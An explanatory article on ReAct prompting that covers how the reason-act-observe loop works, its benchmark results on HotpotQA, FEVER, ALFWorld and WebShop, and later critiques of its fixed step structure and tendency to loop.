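# ReAct prompting: interleaved reasoning and action, and the cost of its fixed structure

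## How a ReAct prompt works, step by step

ReAct, whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting", is a way of prompting a language model to alternate between written reasoning and using tools, such as a search engine, until it finishes a task. Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google introduced the method in *ReAct* (2022). Given a question, the model writes down what it needs to find out, issues a search, receives the result, writes down what the result changes, and searches again if necessary. In the original experiments, this cycle tied answers more closely to retrieved facts than reasoning alone did. Yao and colleagues also reported that it made the reasoning less flexible, and researchers have debated that trade-off since.

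### Models, prompts and tool calls

A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it produces the continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model keeps no memory between calls, so any information it needs, such as a search result, must be in the prompt.

An exemplar is a worked example in the prompt. Because the model continues text, a prompt with six solved questions followed by an unsolved one tends to produce a solution in the same style, without further training. Yao and colleagues used this method in their main experiments with PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and left those parameters unchanged.

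Chain-of-thought prompting uses exemplars that reason in steps before they answer. In the prompts of Yao and colleagues, one question is which magazine started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women. The chain-of-thought exemplar states that Arthur's Magazine started in 1844 and First for Women in 1989, compares the years and answers Arthur's Magazine. Under a prompt like this, the model has to recall the dates from its training. If it produces a wrong date, nothing corrects it, and even flawless reasoning from that date can lead to a wrong answer.

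A tool call, or action, is text that a program outside the model treats as a command. The model cannot open Wikipedia itself, but it can write `search[Arthur's Magazine]`, and a program can detect text in that format, open the page and paste its opening sentences into the prompt. In the tool-using exemplar for the magazine question, two searches return the two starting years from Wikipedia, so the model only has to compare them.

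### The loop

*ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023) contains code that runs the method on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. The script for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, is short enough to follow line by line.

1. The program assembles a prompt from an instruction, six exemplars and the new question. It adds the label "Thought 1:" and sends the whole text to the model.
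2. The model continues the text with a thought, then with a line that begins "Action 1:" and holds a command.
3. The program has set the string "Observation 1:" as a stopping point, so the model's output ends there.
4. The program runs the command on Wikipedia and writes the result after the label "Observation 1:".
5. The program appends the thought, the action and the observation to the prompt, adds "Thought 2:", and calls the model again on the longer text.

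Without the stopping point, the model would make up search results. All six exemplars contain observations, so a model that continues the pattern would write one too. The instruction at the top of the prompt rather encourages this, since it describes the task as "interleaving Thought, Action, Observation steps", as if the model should write all three. The program instead stops the model before it writes an observation and inserts the real one.

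The cycle ends when the model issues the command that submits an answer. If it hasn't done so after seven steps, the program submits an empty answer. Yao and colleagues found that allowing more steps did not help. Only 0.84% of their correct HotpotQA runs needed all seven. For fact checking they set the limit at five steps, and 1.33% of the correct runs used all five.

The script allows the model 100 tokens per call, shared between the thought and the action, which keeps each thought to a sentence or two. If the output lacks the "Action" label in the expected place, the script keeps the first line as the thought, adds the label itself, and calls the model again for the command alone. It counts each of these cases as a bad call and continues.

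The model does not change between rounds, but the prompt gets longer with every step. *Synergizing Reasoning and Acting (ReAct) in LLMs*, a developer's blog post, explains that this keeps the model from losing the context. The sixth call therefore processes the instruction, all the exemplars, the question and the five earlier rounds. The fifth call had already processed most of this text.

### The formal definition

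Yao and colleagues start from a general picture of an agent in an environment. At time $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ from a set of possible actions $\mathcal{A}$. It picks the action according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the context so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Choosing the right action may take a lot of reasoning that isn't written in the context. After two searches in the magazine example, the context holds both years but no comparison of them, and the correct next action, `finish[Arthur's Magazine]`, depends on that comparison. An agent that only acts has to compare the years without writing it down, while it produces the command.

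ReAct enlarges the set of actions. The new set is

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, meaning any text at all. An element of $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It has no effect on the environment, so no observation comes back, and the context grows only by the thought itself:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

An ordinary action adds itself and the resulting observation to the context, so $c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. Formally, a thought differs only in that it produces no observation, so it adds no outside information, only what the model derived from the existing context and its own parameters.

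A thought is therefore useful only if having it in the context makes the next action more likely to be right. The definition doesn't guarantee this, and a false thought enters the context in the same way as a true one.

The space $\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, which Yao and colleagues point out makes learning in the enlarged action space difficult. An agent that started from nothing would have to find the useful sentences among all possible ones. ReAct therefore uses a large pretrained model, which already produces sensible sentences and needs only a few exemplars to produce the kind the task requires. Writing the exemplars takes little skill, because a person solves the task by hand and types out their thoughts alongside the actions they took.

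### Three Wikipedia actions

For question answering and fact checking, Yao and colleagues gave the model three commands.

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that title. If there is no such page, it returns the titles of the five most similar ones.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the current page that contains the string, like the find function in a web browser.
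- `finish[answer]` submits the answer and ends the task.

This search tool is deliberately weak. It mostly retrieves a small part of a page, and only when the model names the page exactly. Much better retrieval systems existed in 2022, but Yao and colleagues wanted to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to force the model to find things by reasoning in words about where to look.

One of the six exemplars asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into. The first thought sets out a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find the area's elevation range. The first search returns a general description that does not mention the eastern sector. A lookup of "eastern sector" on the same page shows that it extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" shows that the name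 covers two different regions, so the next search is for "High Plains (United States)", and that page gives a range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The fifth action submits that range as the answer. Another exemplar demonstrates recovery from a failed search. Wikipedia has no page titled "Adam Clayton Powell", so the model has to pick the film of that name from a list of similar titles.

### The Apple Remote question

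The example at the front of the ReAct paper comes from HotpotQA. It asks which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the Apple Remote was originally meant to work with. The question is difficult because it doesn't name the program. *ALR$^2$* (2024), a paper about answering questions from long documents, uses the same question and lists the facts needed to answer it. Apple designed the remote for a media program called Front Row, which can be controlled with either the Apple Remote or the keyboard function keys, so the answer is the keyboard function keys.

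The ReAct run in the paper takes four turns, and Yao and colleagues describe each of the four thoughts by the job it does.

In the first turn, the thought breaks the question down and makes a plan. The model has to identify the program before it can ask what else controls it, so it starts with the Apple Remote. The observation gives the program's name, Front Row.

In the second thought, the model extracts that name from the observation and identifies Front Row as the next search target. The question alone doesn't contain enough information to plan this query in advance, so unless the model already knows the name from training, it has to wait for the first result.

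In the third thought, the model handles an exception. It has not yet found what it needs about Front Row, so it writes that the plan has to change and tries again. Such exceptions are common with a tool that requires exact page titles, as the High Plains exemplar shows.

In the fourth turn the thought picks out the relevant part of the last observation, and the action submits the answer.

Yao and colleagues also ran a version of the prompt without the thoughts, so that the model only acted. The model took three actions, received three observations, and then failed to produce the correct final command. Yao and colleagues attributed the failure to the last step, which requires reasoning over the question and everything retrieved so far. The paper presents this single run of one question only as an illustration.

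Other systems, including a ReAct one, have also answered this question wrongly. In *ALR$^2$*, the model Command-R had to copy out the relevant facts from a long text before it answered. It correctly found Front Row, then copied out a statement about the Siri Remote, a later Apple device, and gave that as its answer. DSPy, a software framework for building programs around language models, uses the question to demonstrate its own ReAct module, and the demonstration ends with the answer that the Apple Remote and the Siri Remote can control Front Row. That model had both search and the thought-action-observation cycle. Another remote control is a natural wrong guess, and the loop lets the model check such a guess but doesn't ensure that it does.

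### Thoughts in every turn, or only in some

ReAct requires a thought before every action in about half of the original paper, though people often describe this as a general rule.

The exemplars for HotpotQA and the fact-checking test FEVER alternate strictly, with one thought for each action. Yao and colleagues call these dense thoughts. The paper's other two tests are ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores by typing commands, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the player must find and buy a product that fits a description. These tasks can take many actions (an expert may need more than fifty in ALFWorld), most of which need no comment. Their exemplars therefore contain sparse thoughts, and the model's own output determines where thoughts appear. In *ReAct*, a short post on Google's research blog, Yao and Cao (2022) make the same distinction between tasks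 where reasoning matters most and tasks with many actions.

Thoughts are sparse in the ALFWorld exemplars in Yao's code. One exemplar, in which the player must find an apple and put it on a side table, has two thoughts for twelve actions. The player starts with a thought that lists the likely places for an apple, beginning with the fridge. Ten commands follow with no thought between them, as the player checks the fridge, three dining tables, the side table, the countertop, the sink and finally the garbage can, where the apple is. The second thought comes when the goal changes, and notes that the player has the apple and must now take it to the side table. Two more commands finish the task.

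The code for these games also handles thoughts differently. The model produces one line per call. If the line starts with "think:", the program replaces the game's response with "OK.", so a thought does get a reply, but an empty one. Each thought also uses one of the 49 turns allowed per game, so an agent that thought before every command could issue only about half as many commands.

Some later prompts dropped the distinction. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard ReAct agent with a design that adds separate models to vet each action and to decide when a task is complete. For the ReAct baseline, they wrote one prompt for all tasks. It tells the model to respond with "exactly ONE Thought and ONE Action per response" and adds, "Do NOT plan multiple steps ahead."

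Both instructions go beyond the 2022 method. One of the two benchmarks in the study is SWE-bench Verified, where the agent must fix real bugs in software projects. The baseline agent's median run there took between 34 and 52 steps, depending on the model, and this prompt requires a thought at every step. Yao and colleagues let thoughts be sparse in long tasks of this kind. The ban on planning is stranger, because the opening thought in the Colorado exemplar is a three-stage plan, and Yao and colleagues list planning among the uses of thoughts. So an experiment that uses the 2026 prompt as "ReAct" tests a stricter method than the one in the original paper, and the extra rules may partly explain a poor result.

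There is a reasonable case for the stricter wording. Vohra and colleagues gave the same prompt to the baseline and to the main model in their system, on both benchmarks, so that any difference in results would come from the design around the model. The 2022 prompts had little need to explain how the cycle runs, because six worked examples showed it. The prompt from Vohra and colleagues has no examples, so the instruction has to explain the cycle.

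### The step constraint and the format constraint

The 2026 prompt contains two kinds of rule, and the difference between them matters for any argument about what ReAct costs.

The step constraint requires the model to produce one thought and one action per turn, then wait for the result. This limits how much it can reason and do before it receives new information. The format constraint requires the output to follow a syntax that a program can parse, including labels, brackets and quotation marks. It would apply even if the model were completely free to choose when to think.

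A prompt can change the format without changing the step constraint, or the reverse. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, has a ReAct agent whose output appears in *Synergizing Reasoning and Acting (ReAct) in LLMs*. It puts the name of the tool on a line labelled "Action" and the search terms on a separate line labelled "Action Input", where Yao's code has a single line with brackets, but the steps are the same. A prompt could also keep the brackets and remove the step constraint, by letting the model write five `search[...]` commands in one response and having the program run them all before the model continues. The ALFWorld prompts loosen the constraint only partly, since they make the thought optional but keep the wait after each command.

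The model has to follow the format in only two of the three parts, the thought and the action. The program writes the observation, which can take any form, so the model cannot get its syntax wrong.

In Yao's HotpotQA script, the program also supplies the "Thought" label, and the thought is free text that no parser inspects. The model only has to write a line with the right "Action" label and a command in the right form. If the label is missing, the program calls the model again. This format constraint is light. The script's step constraint is heavier and much harder to escape, because the program ends the model's output before the observation even if the model would have continued.

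Vohra and colleagues set stricter format rules. Their prompt requires the raw command after the "Action" label, with no code blocks, backticks, comments or other text, because a program will execute the line as written. It also forbids putting "Action" and "Final Answer" in the same response. A model can reason well about a software bug and still break the format by wrapping its command in the usual backticks. A more forgiving parser could accept that command, but it would not help a model that had worked out its next three commands and had to hold two of them back, because that restriction comes from the step constraint.

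## The case for interleaving reasoning with action

Before ReAct, research on reasoning with language models was mostly separate from research on acting with them. In chain-of-thought prompting, models wrote out their reasoning but had nothing to check their facts against. In work on agents, models issued commands to web browsers, games and robots, usually without writing down any reasoning about the goal. Yao and colleagues argued that models that only reason invent facts, that models that only act lose track of the goal, and that alternating the two fixes both problems.

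### How each half corrects the other

The Apple Remote question produced both failures. When PaLM-540B reasoned without tools, it wrote that Apple had designed the remote for Apple TV, that an iPhone, iPad or iPod Touch can control Apple TV, and that the answer was therefore those devices. The inference is fine, but its first premise is wrong. The actions-only run reached the right page, for the Front Row software, but then submitted "yes" when the answer should have been a device.

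The FEVER claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010 shows how the three methods differ. Reasoning from memory, the model wrote that the film was American and made in 2010, and labeled the claim supported. The actions-only model searched for the film and also labeled the claim supported. The ReAct model ran the same search, wrote that the film dates from 2007, and labeled the claim refuted. The only visible difference between the last two runs is that the ReAct model wrote down the comparison.

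Yao and colleagues argue that reasoning and acting help each other, and they call the two directions "reason to act" and "act to reason". They compare this to a cook who silently talks through the recipe between steps, notices that there is no salt and decides to use soy sauce instead, and opens a cookbook to look up what they can't remember. In a later essay, *The Second Half*, Yao applies the argument to games. People do far better on their first try at an unfamiliar game than agents that learn by trial and error, and Yao's explanation is that people can think as well as issue the game's commands. A player in a dungeon can reason that the place is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that a locked chest might contain one. Yao calls this kind of thinking "a strange kind of action".

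### Question answering and fact checking

The 2022 experiments compared prompts on a single model, PaLM-540B. The scores are low by present standards, so they are mainly useful for comparing methods.

| Test | ReAct | Actions only | CoT | Plain prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (exact match, %) | 27.4 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 28.7 |
| FEVER (accuracy, %) | 60.9 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 57.1 |
| ALFWorld (success, best prompt, %) | 71 | 45 | not run | not run |
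| WebShop (success, %) | 40.0 | 30.1 | not run | not run |

For HotpotQA and FEVER, the model received the question or claim without any supporting passage. Yao and colleagues picked training cases at random, six for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and wrote a full ReAct solution to each. They made the prompts for the other three methods by deleting parts of these solutions. Deleting the thoughts gives an actions-only prompt, deleting the actions and observations gives a chain-of-thought prompt, and deleting all three leaves only the question and answer, which is plain prompting. All four methods used the same solved cases, so a difference in score should come from the deleted part.

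ReAct beat actions alone by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. It beat chain-of-thought prompting by 4.6 points on FEVER but lost to it by 2.0 on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues explain the FEVER result by saying that a true claim and a false one may differ only in a detail, such as a year, that a model needs to look up.

The HotpotQA result complicates the case for interleaving. PaLM-540B scored 28.7 with plain prompting, which used no tools or reasoning, and did slightly worse with both methods that could search Wikipedia, the source of the answers. This was partly because Yao and colleagues deliberately kept the search tool weak, and a better one might have changed the order. The scoring also worked against live search in at least one case. ReAct found the current size of a hotel, which did not match the label because the hotel had grown since the answer was recorded.

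Chance could also account for gaps of this size. In a side experiment, Yao and colleagues ran ReAct with PaLM-540B on a random 500 HotpotQA questions and got 29.4, two points above their main figure for the same model and method. That difference is as large as the gap between ReAct and CoT, and slightly larger than the gap between ReAct and actions alone. The HotpotQA results therefore don't establish whether ReAct helps or hurts. FEVER is better evidence, though the gain from adding thoughts is small there too. Yao and colleagues got their best scores on both tests by combining ReAct with CoT, and they attributed part of the HotpotQA shortfall to ReAct's fixed cycle.

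### Household chores and shopping

The larger gains came from tasks with many steps. One ALFWorld game asks the player to put a clean knife on a countertop. The actions-only model found a knife at the second place it looked. It then walked to another countertop and tried to clean the knife in the sink from there, which had no effect. The model never went to the sink, and repeated the same few commands until the run ended.

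The ReAct model took much longer to find a knife. Its opening thoughts listed the likely places, with cabinets first, and it checked eleven of them without opening the closed cabinets and drawers. When it picked up the knife, it wrote that the next step was to go to the sink and clean it, and it did so. In this game, the thoughts didn't improve the search, but they did help the model keep track of which step came next, as Yao and colleagues claim they do.

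ALFWorld has six types of household task. For each type, Yao and colleagues randomly chose three training games and wrote solutions with sparse thoughts. Each prompt contained two of the three solutions, and using every ordered pair gave six prompts per type. Removing the thoughts gave six matching actions-only prompts. They tested all of these prompts on 134 games that the model had not seen.

The best set of ReAct prompts solved 71% of the games, and the best actions-only set solved 45%. Even the worst ReAct set solved 48%. BUTLER, an agent trained by imitating 100,000 expert games per chore type, solved 37%.

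The headline figure of 71% is the best of six attempts, chosen on the same games used to calculate the score. A single ReAct prompt should be expected to score nearer the average of 57%. Scores ranged from 48% to 71%, a wide spread given that the prompts differed only in which two of three solved games they contained and in what order. Yao and colleagues describe ReAct as robust to the choice of prompt, but this applies much less to its absolute score than to its lead over actions alone.

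The ReAct paper gives no average for actions alone, but it reports that ReAct's relative gain averaged 62% over the six paired trials, which implies an average of roughly 35% without thoughts. That would make the average gap about 22 points, close to the 26 points between the two best sets.

ReAct's advantage is smaller when the results are broken down by chore type. Yao and colleagues list the best score on each of the six types, and these scores average 64% for actions alone and 75% for ReAct. The 64% is far above the 45% that actions alone scored overall, so the best prompts for different chores almost certainly came from different sets. A developer would pick the best prompt for each chore, which would shrink the advantage of thoughts to about 11 points. There would be no advantage on the chore that involves two objects, where both methods reached 41%. The thoughts seem to have helped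 most where the prompt was not already good.

How much the model reasoned in these games is unclear, because every prompt contained two solved games of the same type as the test game. In the exemplar for the cleaning chore, the first thought is a plan to "find and take a lettuce, then clean it with sinkbasin". The first thought in the knife game has the same wording with "knife" in place of "lettuce". The actions-only prompts came from the same games, so this similarity does not bias the comparison between the two methods. But the model may have used the thoughts as a template to fill in, and ALFWorld cannot show whether ReAct would help on a chore that the exemplars don't cover. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varies the exemplars and attributes the ALFWorld gains to this resemblance.

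The actions-only baseline prompt that Yao and colleagues printed for the cleaning chore still contains one thought, a line near the end about putting the washed lettuce on the table. If the model saw that line, the baseline will have benefited a little, so the mistake, if anything, understates ReAct's lead on that chore.

WebShop provides clearer evidence than ALFWorld because the text on its pages varies far more. The site holds 1.18 million real products. Each method got one example and the same 500 shopping instructions, and a purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement. ReAct succeeded on 40.0% and actions alone on 30.1%, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The average score, which gives partial credit for each requested attribute, rose less, from 62.3 with actions alone to 66.6 with ReAct. An agent trained on more than 10,000 instructions succeeded on 28.7%,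 and human experts on 59.6%.

One shopping task was to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. The actions-only model opened the first search result, a hundred-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85, and bought it. The ReAct model wrote a sentence about each of the three results, rejected two, opened the third, selected the right flavour and pack size, and received the full score.

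Yao and colleagues also tried the ReAct prompts on GPT-3, which solved 78.4% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 70.9% for PaLM. They did not test GPT-3 without the thoughts, so the result shows that the prompts work on another model but not whether the thoughts improve its performance.

### Free thoughts against obligatory ones

An ablation removes or alters one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. The most informative ablation in the ReAct paper tests what kind of thought helps. It starts from Inner Monologue, a 2022 method for controlling robots that gives the model text about its surroundings after each action. Yao and colleagues considered Inner Monologue the closest earlier work, but objected that its "monologue" only restates the state of the environment and what the robot still has to do.

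To test the difference, they rewrote the thoughts in their ALFWorld exemplars and called the result ReAct-IM. A thought now came before nearly every command, and it could only break down the current goal or name the current subgoal. It could not record that a subgoal was complete, work out the next one, or use common knowledge about where people keep things. In the lettuce exemplar, the sentence "First I need to find a lettuce" appears before each of four consecutive commands, until the player has the lettuce.

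Replacing free thoughts with status reports lowered the success rate of the best set of prompts from 71% to 53%, and the average from 57% to 48%. In a game that required a clean knife, the ReAct-IM model wrote that it needed to find one, picked up a dirty knife, put it on the countertop, and then repeatedly tried to put it there again. Yao and colleagues suggest that the wording of the thought led the model to treat the knife as already clean.

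This result favours letting the model write a thought when it has something to work out over requiring one every time. However, the reports in the ablation were both more frequent and poorer in content, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss came from each change. More frequent thoughts do leave fewer turns for acting in this game, because each thought uses up one of the limited turns in Yao's code.

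ReAct-IM's status reports beat ReAct's free thoughts on the cleaning chore, by 59% to 39% on average and by 68% to 58% with the best prompt. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that ReAct led on only five of the six chores, but the failed run they chose to print comes from the cleaning chore. Perhaps a constant reminder helps when the usual mistake is skipping the washing.

ReAct-IM scored 53%, above the 45% for the best actions-only set, so the ablation does not show that obligatory thoughts are useless. But it fits poorly with later ReAct prompts that require a thought before every action in long tasks, because the original evidence for ReAct in such tasks supports letting the model choose when to think.

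### Later comparisons with acting alone

The 2022 tests gave the model exemplars, so they can't separate the value of thinking from the value of a worked example that contains thoughts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by giving agents instructions but no exemplars. It has models act as customer service agents for a shop and an airline. Each agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools that read and change a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the correct state and its replies contain the information the customer needed. On the shop tasks, agents that wrote a thought before each action consistently did better than agents that wrote only the action.

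The reasoning may help the model connect observations and actions whose formats it has not met before. Acting without reasoning led to errors that resemble invented facts. When GPT-3.5 only acted, it averaged 6.34 tool calls per task with nonexistent customer, product or order identifiers. With native tool calling (tool use that its developers trained it for), it averaged 2.08.

Two other findings from that study limit the case for ReAct as a prompt. With the strongest models, native tool calling consistently beat both text formats, including the one with thoughts. Performance also did not improve when the researchers gave the native tool-calling agents a "think" function, which let them write a thought as a tool call. The researchers guessed that the models had not been trained to reason that way.

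A similar think tool did help in 2026. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a group of cooperating agents that solve visual puzzles by inferring a rule from a few examples. The system solved 57.50% of the puzzles within two tries with the think tool and 51.75% without it, though it cost 32% less to run without the tool. The difference in puzzles solved is too large to put down to chance. But CoT in a single call solved 30.00%, so the system kept about four fifths of its lead over CoT without the tool. The experiment does not show whether the benefit came from having a separate place to think or simply from writing more text, and the 2022 comparisons leave a similar doubt.

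### Reading the record and editing the thoughts

Beyond accuracy, Yao and colleagues claim that people can interpret and trust a ReAct run more easily than a run by a method that lacks either reasoning or action. The program writes the observations in a ReAct trajectory, so a reader can see which facts came from the tool and which the model supplied. A reader of a chain of thought can't tell from the text whether the model recalled a fact or invented it.

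A record of interleaved reasoning and actions can expose bad reasoning behind a correct answer. One HotpotQA question asks which board game came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. The model's search for San Marco returned a district of Venice, and its search for About Time returned nothing. The model then wrote that *About Time* is a 2013 film, concluded that *San Marco* came first, and was marked correct. Someone who saw only the answer would have no reason to doubt it, but the record shows that neither search found a board game.

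The thoughts don't necessarily show what caused an action, though. In the banana chip purchase, the model's last thought before buying identified the pack of six as the right option, but two clicks later the model chose the pack of sixteen, which the customer wanted. A reader who took the thought as an explanation would be wrong about why the purchase succeeded.

The other claimed benefit is that a person can correct the model by editing its thoughts. In one ALFWorld game, a ReAct run failed because one of its thoughts contained a false statement. A person deleted the false sentence and added a few hints to a later thought, and the model then changed course and finished the task. This works because the earlier thoughts are part of the prompt, whoever wrote them. Yao and colleagues point out that the person edited only two thoughts, whereas playing the game by hand would have meant typing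 dozens of commands. They add that an actions-only agent is difficult to redirect in this way, since changing a few of its commands might not change the rest of its behaviour.

The example is good evidence that thoughts can affect actions, at least in that game, because the edits changed nothing else. It is weak evidence that the method is practical, because Yao and colleagues show only one game, in which the person already knew what had gone wrong, and they left systematic study for later. Supervising an agent this way saves typing, but someone still has to read the thoughts closely enough to catch the false one.

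Later researchers have tried to automate the editing. In one set-up in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), a second model checks each thought and action the agent proposes before the action runs. If it judges the step faulty, it rewrites the reasoning and gives the agent the new version as a hint for producing a new action. Another variant replaces the reasoning but keeps the agent's original action, so the edit can affect only later steps.

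## The case that the fixed cycle weakens reasoning

An early criticism of ReAct appears in the paper that introduced it. ReAct had scored slightly below chain-of-thought prompting on HotpotQA, and Yao and colleagues read the model's output to find out why. They concluded that interleaving reasoning and action kept the model closer to the facts, but that "such a structural constraint also reduces its flexibility in formulating reasoning steps".

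### Two hundred runs sorted by hand

For each method, ReAct and CoT, the ReAct paper sampled 50 random runs with correct answers and 50 with wrong answers, then sorted them by what went right or wrong. Sound reasoning and real facts supported 94% of ReAct's correct answers and 86% of CoT's. The other correct answers relied on invented material, like the *San Marco* answer.

ReAct and CoT made very different mixes of errors. The last two columns below convert shares of failures into shares of all questions, using the failure rates of 72.6% for ReAct and 70.6% for CoT.

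| Type of failure | ReAct, % of failures | CoT, % of failures | ReAct, % of all questions | CoT, % of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 47 | 16 | 34 | 11 |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0 | 56 | 0 | 40 |
| Unhelpful search result | 23 | none | 17 | none |
| Right answer, worded differently from the label | 29 | 28 | 21 | 20 |

Reasoning errors can make up a larger share of failures even when the reasoning is no worse. Removing every CoT failure caused by hallucination would raise the share of reasoning errors from 16% to 36%, with no change in how the model reasoned. ReAct had no hallucination failures, so its 47% share of reasoning errors could in principle have arisen the same way.

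It isn't, because the gap survives when the base is all questions. ReAct lost 34% of them to reasoning errors and CoT lost 11%.

One further correction favours ReAct. A CoT run that starts from an invented date is counted as invention, however bad its later reasoning, so many CoT runs were never tested on reasoning from true facts. If we leave out the runs spoiled by invention and, for ReAct, those spoiled by a useless search, CoT keeps 56% of its questions and makes a reasoning error on 20% of those. ReAct keeps 82% and makes a reasoning error on 42% of those. ReAct's reasoning-error rate is then about twice CoT's, down from three times, which is still a large difference.

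The errors in the last row of the table lower both methods' overall scores. About a fifth of all questions were marked wrong because the answer was worded differently from the label, such as "Israeli" where the label was "Israel-American". If those answers counted as correct, both methods would score about 49%.

### How far the labels can be trusted

The percentages are rough because there were only about fifty failures per method. Allowing for chance, the share of questions that ReAct lost to reasoning errors could plausibly be 25% to 44%, and the CoT share 6% to 20%. These ranges don't overlap, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the difference.

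A bigger worry is that the categories overlap, because "invented" covers reasoning as well as facts. Two CoT runs got the dates right and then compared them wrongly, but they were classified differently. In one, the model gave 1987 and 1961 as the birth years of two basketball players and concluded that the one born in 1987 was older. Yao and colleagues use this run as their example of a reasoning error. In the other, the model dated Vanderbilt University to 1873 and Emory University to 1836, reasoned that Vanderbilt came first, and then answered Emory. They use this run to illustrate a correct answer reached through invention, because the labels for correct answers had no separate category for bad reasoning.

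Still, many failures would have to be mislabeled to erase the result. The two methods would match on reasoning errors only if 58% of the CoT failures labeled as invention were actually reasoning errors.

The weak search tool probably inflated ReAct's figure for reasoning errors. Yao and colleagues observed that an uninformative search disrupts the reasoning that follows, so a run that failed this way could have been labeled either a search error or a reasoning error.

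The labeled runs show that PaLM-540B reasoned worse under the whole ReAct arrangement than when it answered from memory, but they don't establish that the structure caused the errors. A ReAct run differs from a CoT run in several ways at once. The thoughts are short and actions interrupt them, the prompt fills up with Wikipedia text, and the model has to decide what to search for, which CoT never requires and which the model can get wrong. To isolate the effect of the structure, a researcher would have to keep the tool and vary only how much the model can write before it must act.

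### Early commitment and bad results

The fixed cycle may weaken reasoning by making the model commit to its next action before it has worked out a whole argument. A question in the labeled sample names nine people in the cast of *Hairspray* and asks for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. The ReAct model's first thought was that it needed to search for all nine. It searched for Harvey Fierstein, then Linda Hart, and continued down the list, but it had a limit of seven steps and could not have finished. The obvious alternative was to search for the musical itself. A little more thought before the first search might have caught the problem.

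Builders of newer agents have reached the same conclusion. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a command-line coding agent and argues that reasoning and acting in the same turn "limits deliberation", and that the tool descriptions in the prompt create pressure to act quickly. The agent therefore has a separate thinking phase before each action. This is a design rationale and not a measurement, though it comes from people who had to make the system work.

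The mechanism has limits. The original method allows a thought to contain a full plan, as in the Colorado exemplar, and some plans have to wait for the first result, as in the Apple Remote question. Early commitment should do the most harm when the model could have worked out the solution in advance.

A second possibility is that a poor search result steers the next thought. In CoT each step follows from the model's own reasoning, while in ReAct the latest observation sits at the end of the prompt and the model continues from there. In one labeled failure, the question was about a goddess associated with Frigg. The model searched for "goddess frigg", for which Wikipedia had no page, but the suggestions that came back included Freyja, another Norse goddess. The model's next thought was to retry the search with "Frigg" rather than follow up this useful lead.

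*TIDE* (2026) offers some indirect support. It compares agents that see their whole history with agents that see only the task and the latest observation. In FrozenLake, a grid puzzle whose solution a player can deduce from the start, several models did better without the history. The effect was most common among open models. The history contains the agent's own moves as well as the results, so the comparison can't show whether bad results or the length of the record did the harm. But it suggests that adding each step to the context can hurt when the task needs deduction more than information.

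### Getting stuck in a loop

Yao and colleagues found a frequent error in ReAct that they did not see in CoT, in which the model repeats its earlier thoughts and actions and fails to break out of the loop. They counted it as a reasoning error. Suppose a search returns nothing useful. The model writes a thought that leads to the same search, and Wikipedia returns the same sentences. The prompt now contains two copies of the same step and no new information, which makes a third copy even more likely. The loop continues until the model reaches the step limit.

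The actions-only agent looped in the knife game just as the ReAct-IM agent did, so looping does not require thoughts. It seems to come from a transcript that grows by one similar step at a time.

Yao and colleagues suspected that the repetition came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Once a repeat is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding has no randomness that could lead the model to a different one. They suggested beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations, but left it for later work.

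*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) directly measured how much text already in the transcript makes a model more likely to repeat it. The experiment stopped a transcript just before a tool call that was bound to fail and recorded the probability of that call. It then added the call and its error message to the transcript, as a ReAct program does, and measured again. Averaged over six small models, the probability of the failed call among four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

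To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. The call's text alone still accounted for 83% of the effect. Neither a more detailed error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. A second and a third failure of the same call made another repeat even more likely.

These six models have between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. A trend line through all six reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan warns against relying on that figure, which is sensible because PaLM got stuck in loops at 540 billion.

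A larger model, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, produced what looks like the opposite result. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 300 points in its runs and either kept or deleted the record of the latest completed call. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and in 48.8% without it, so here the record reduced repetition.

The difference probably comes from who chose the call. Gumaan wrote the failing calls in advance, and the models were unlikely to produce them unprompted, so including them in the transcript could make them much more likely. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had just chosen, so deleting the record returned it to the situation in which it had chosen them. Gumaan found the same effect in live runs with a half-billion-parameter model, where deleting failed attempts raised the share of failed calls that exactly repeated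 an earlier failure from 31% to 80%.

A program that runs an agent has to preserve the fact that a call failed, preferably without the call's exact text. When Gumaan replaced each failed call with a short description of the failure, exact repeats fell from 31% to 16%, although with only 24 tasks the drop could be chance.

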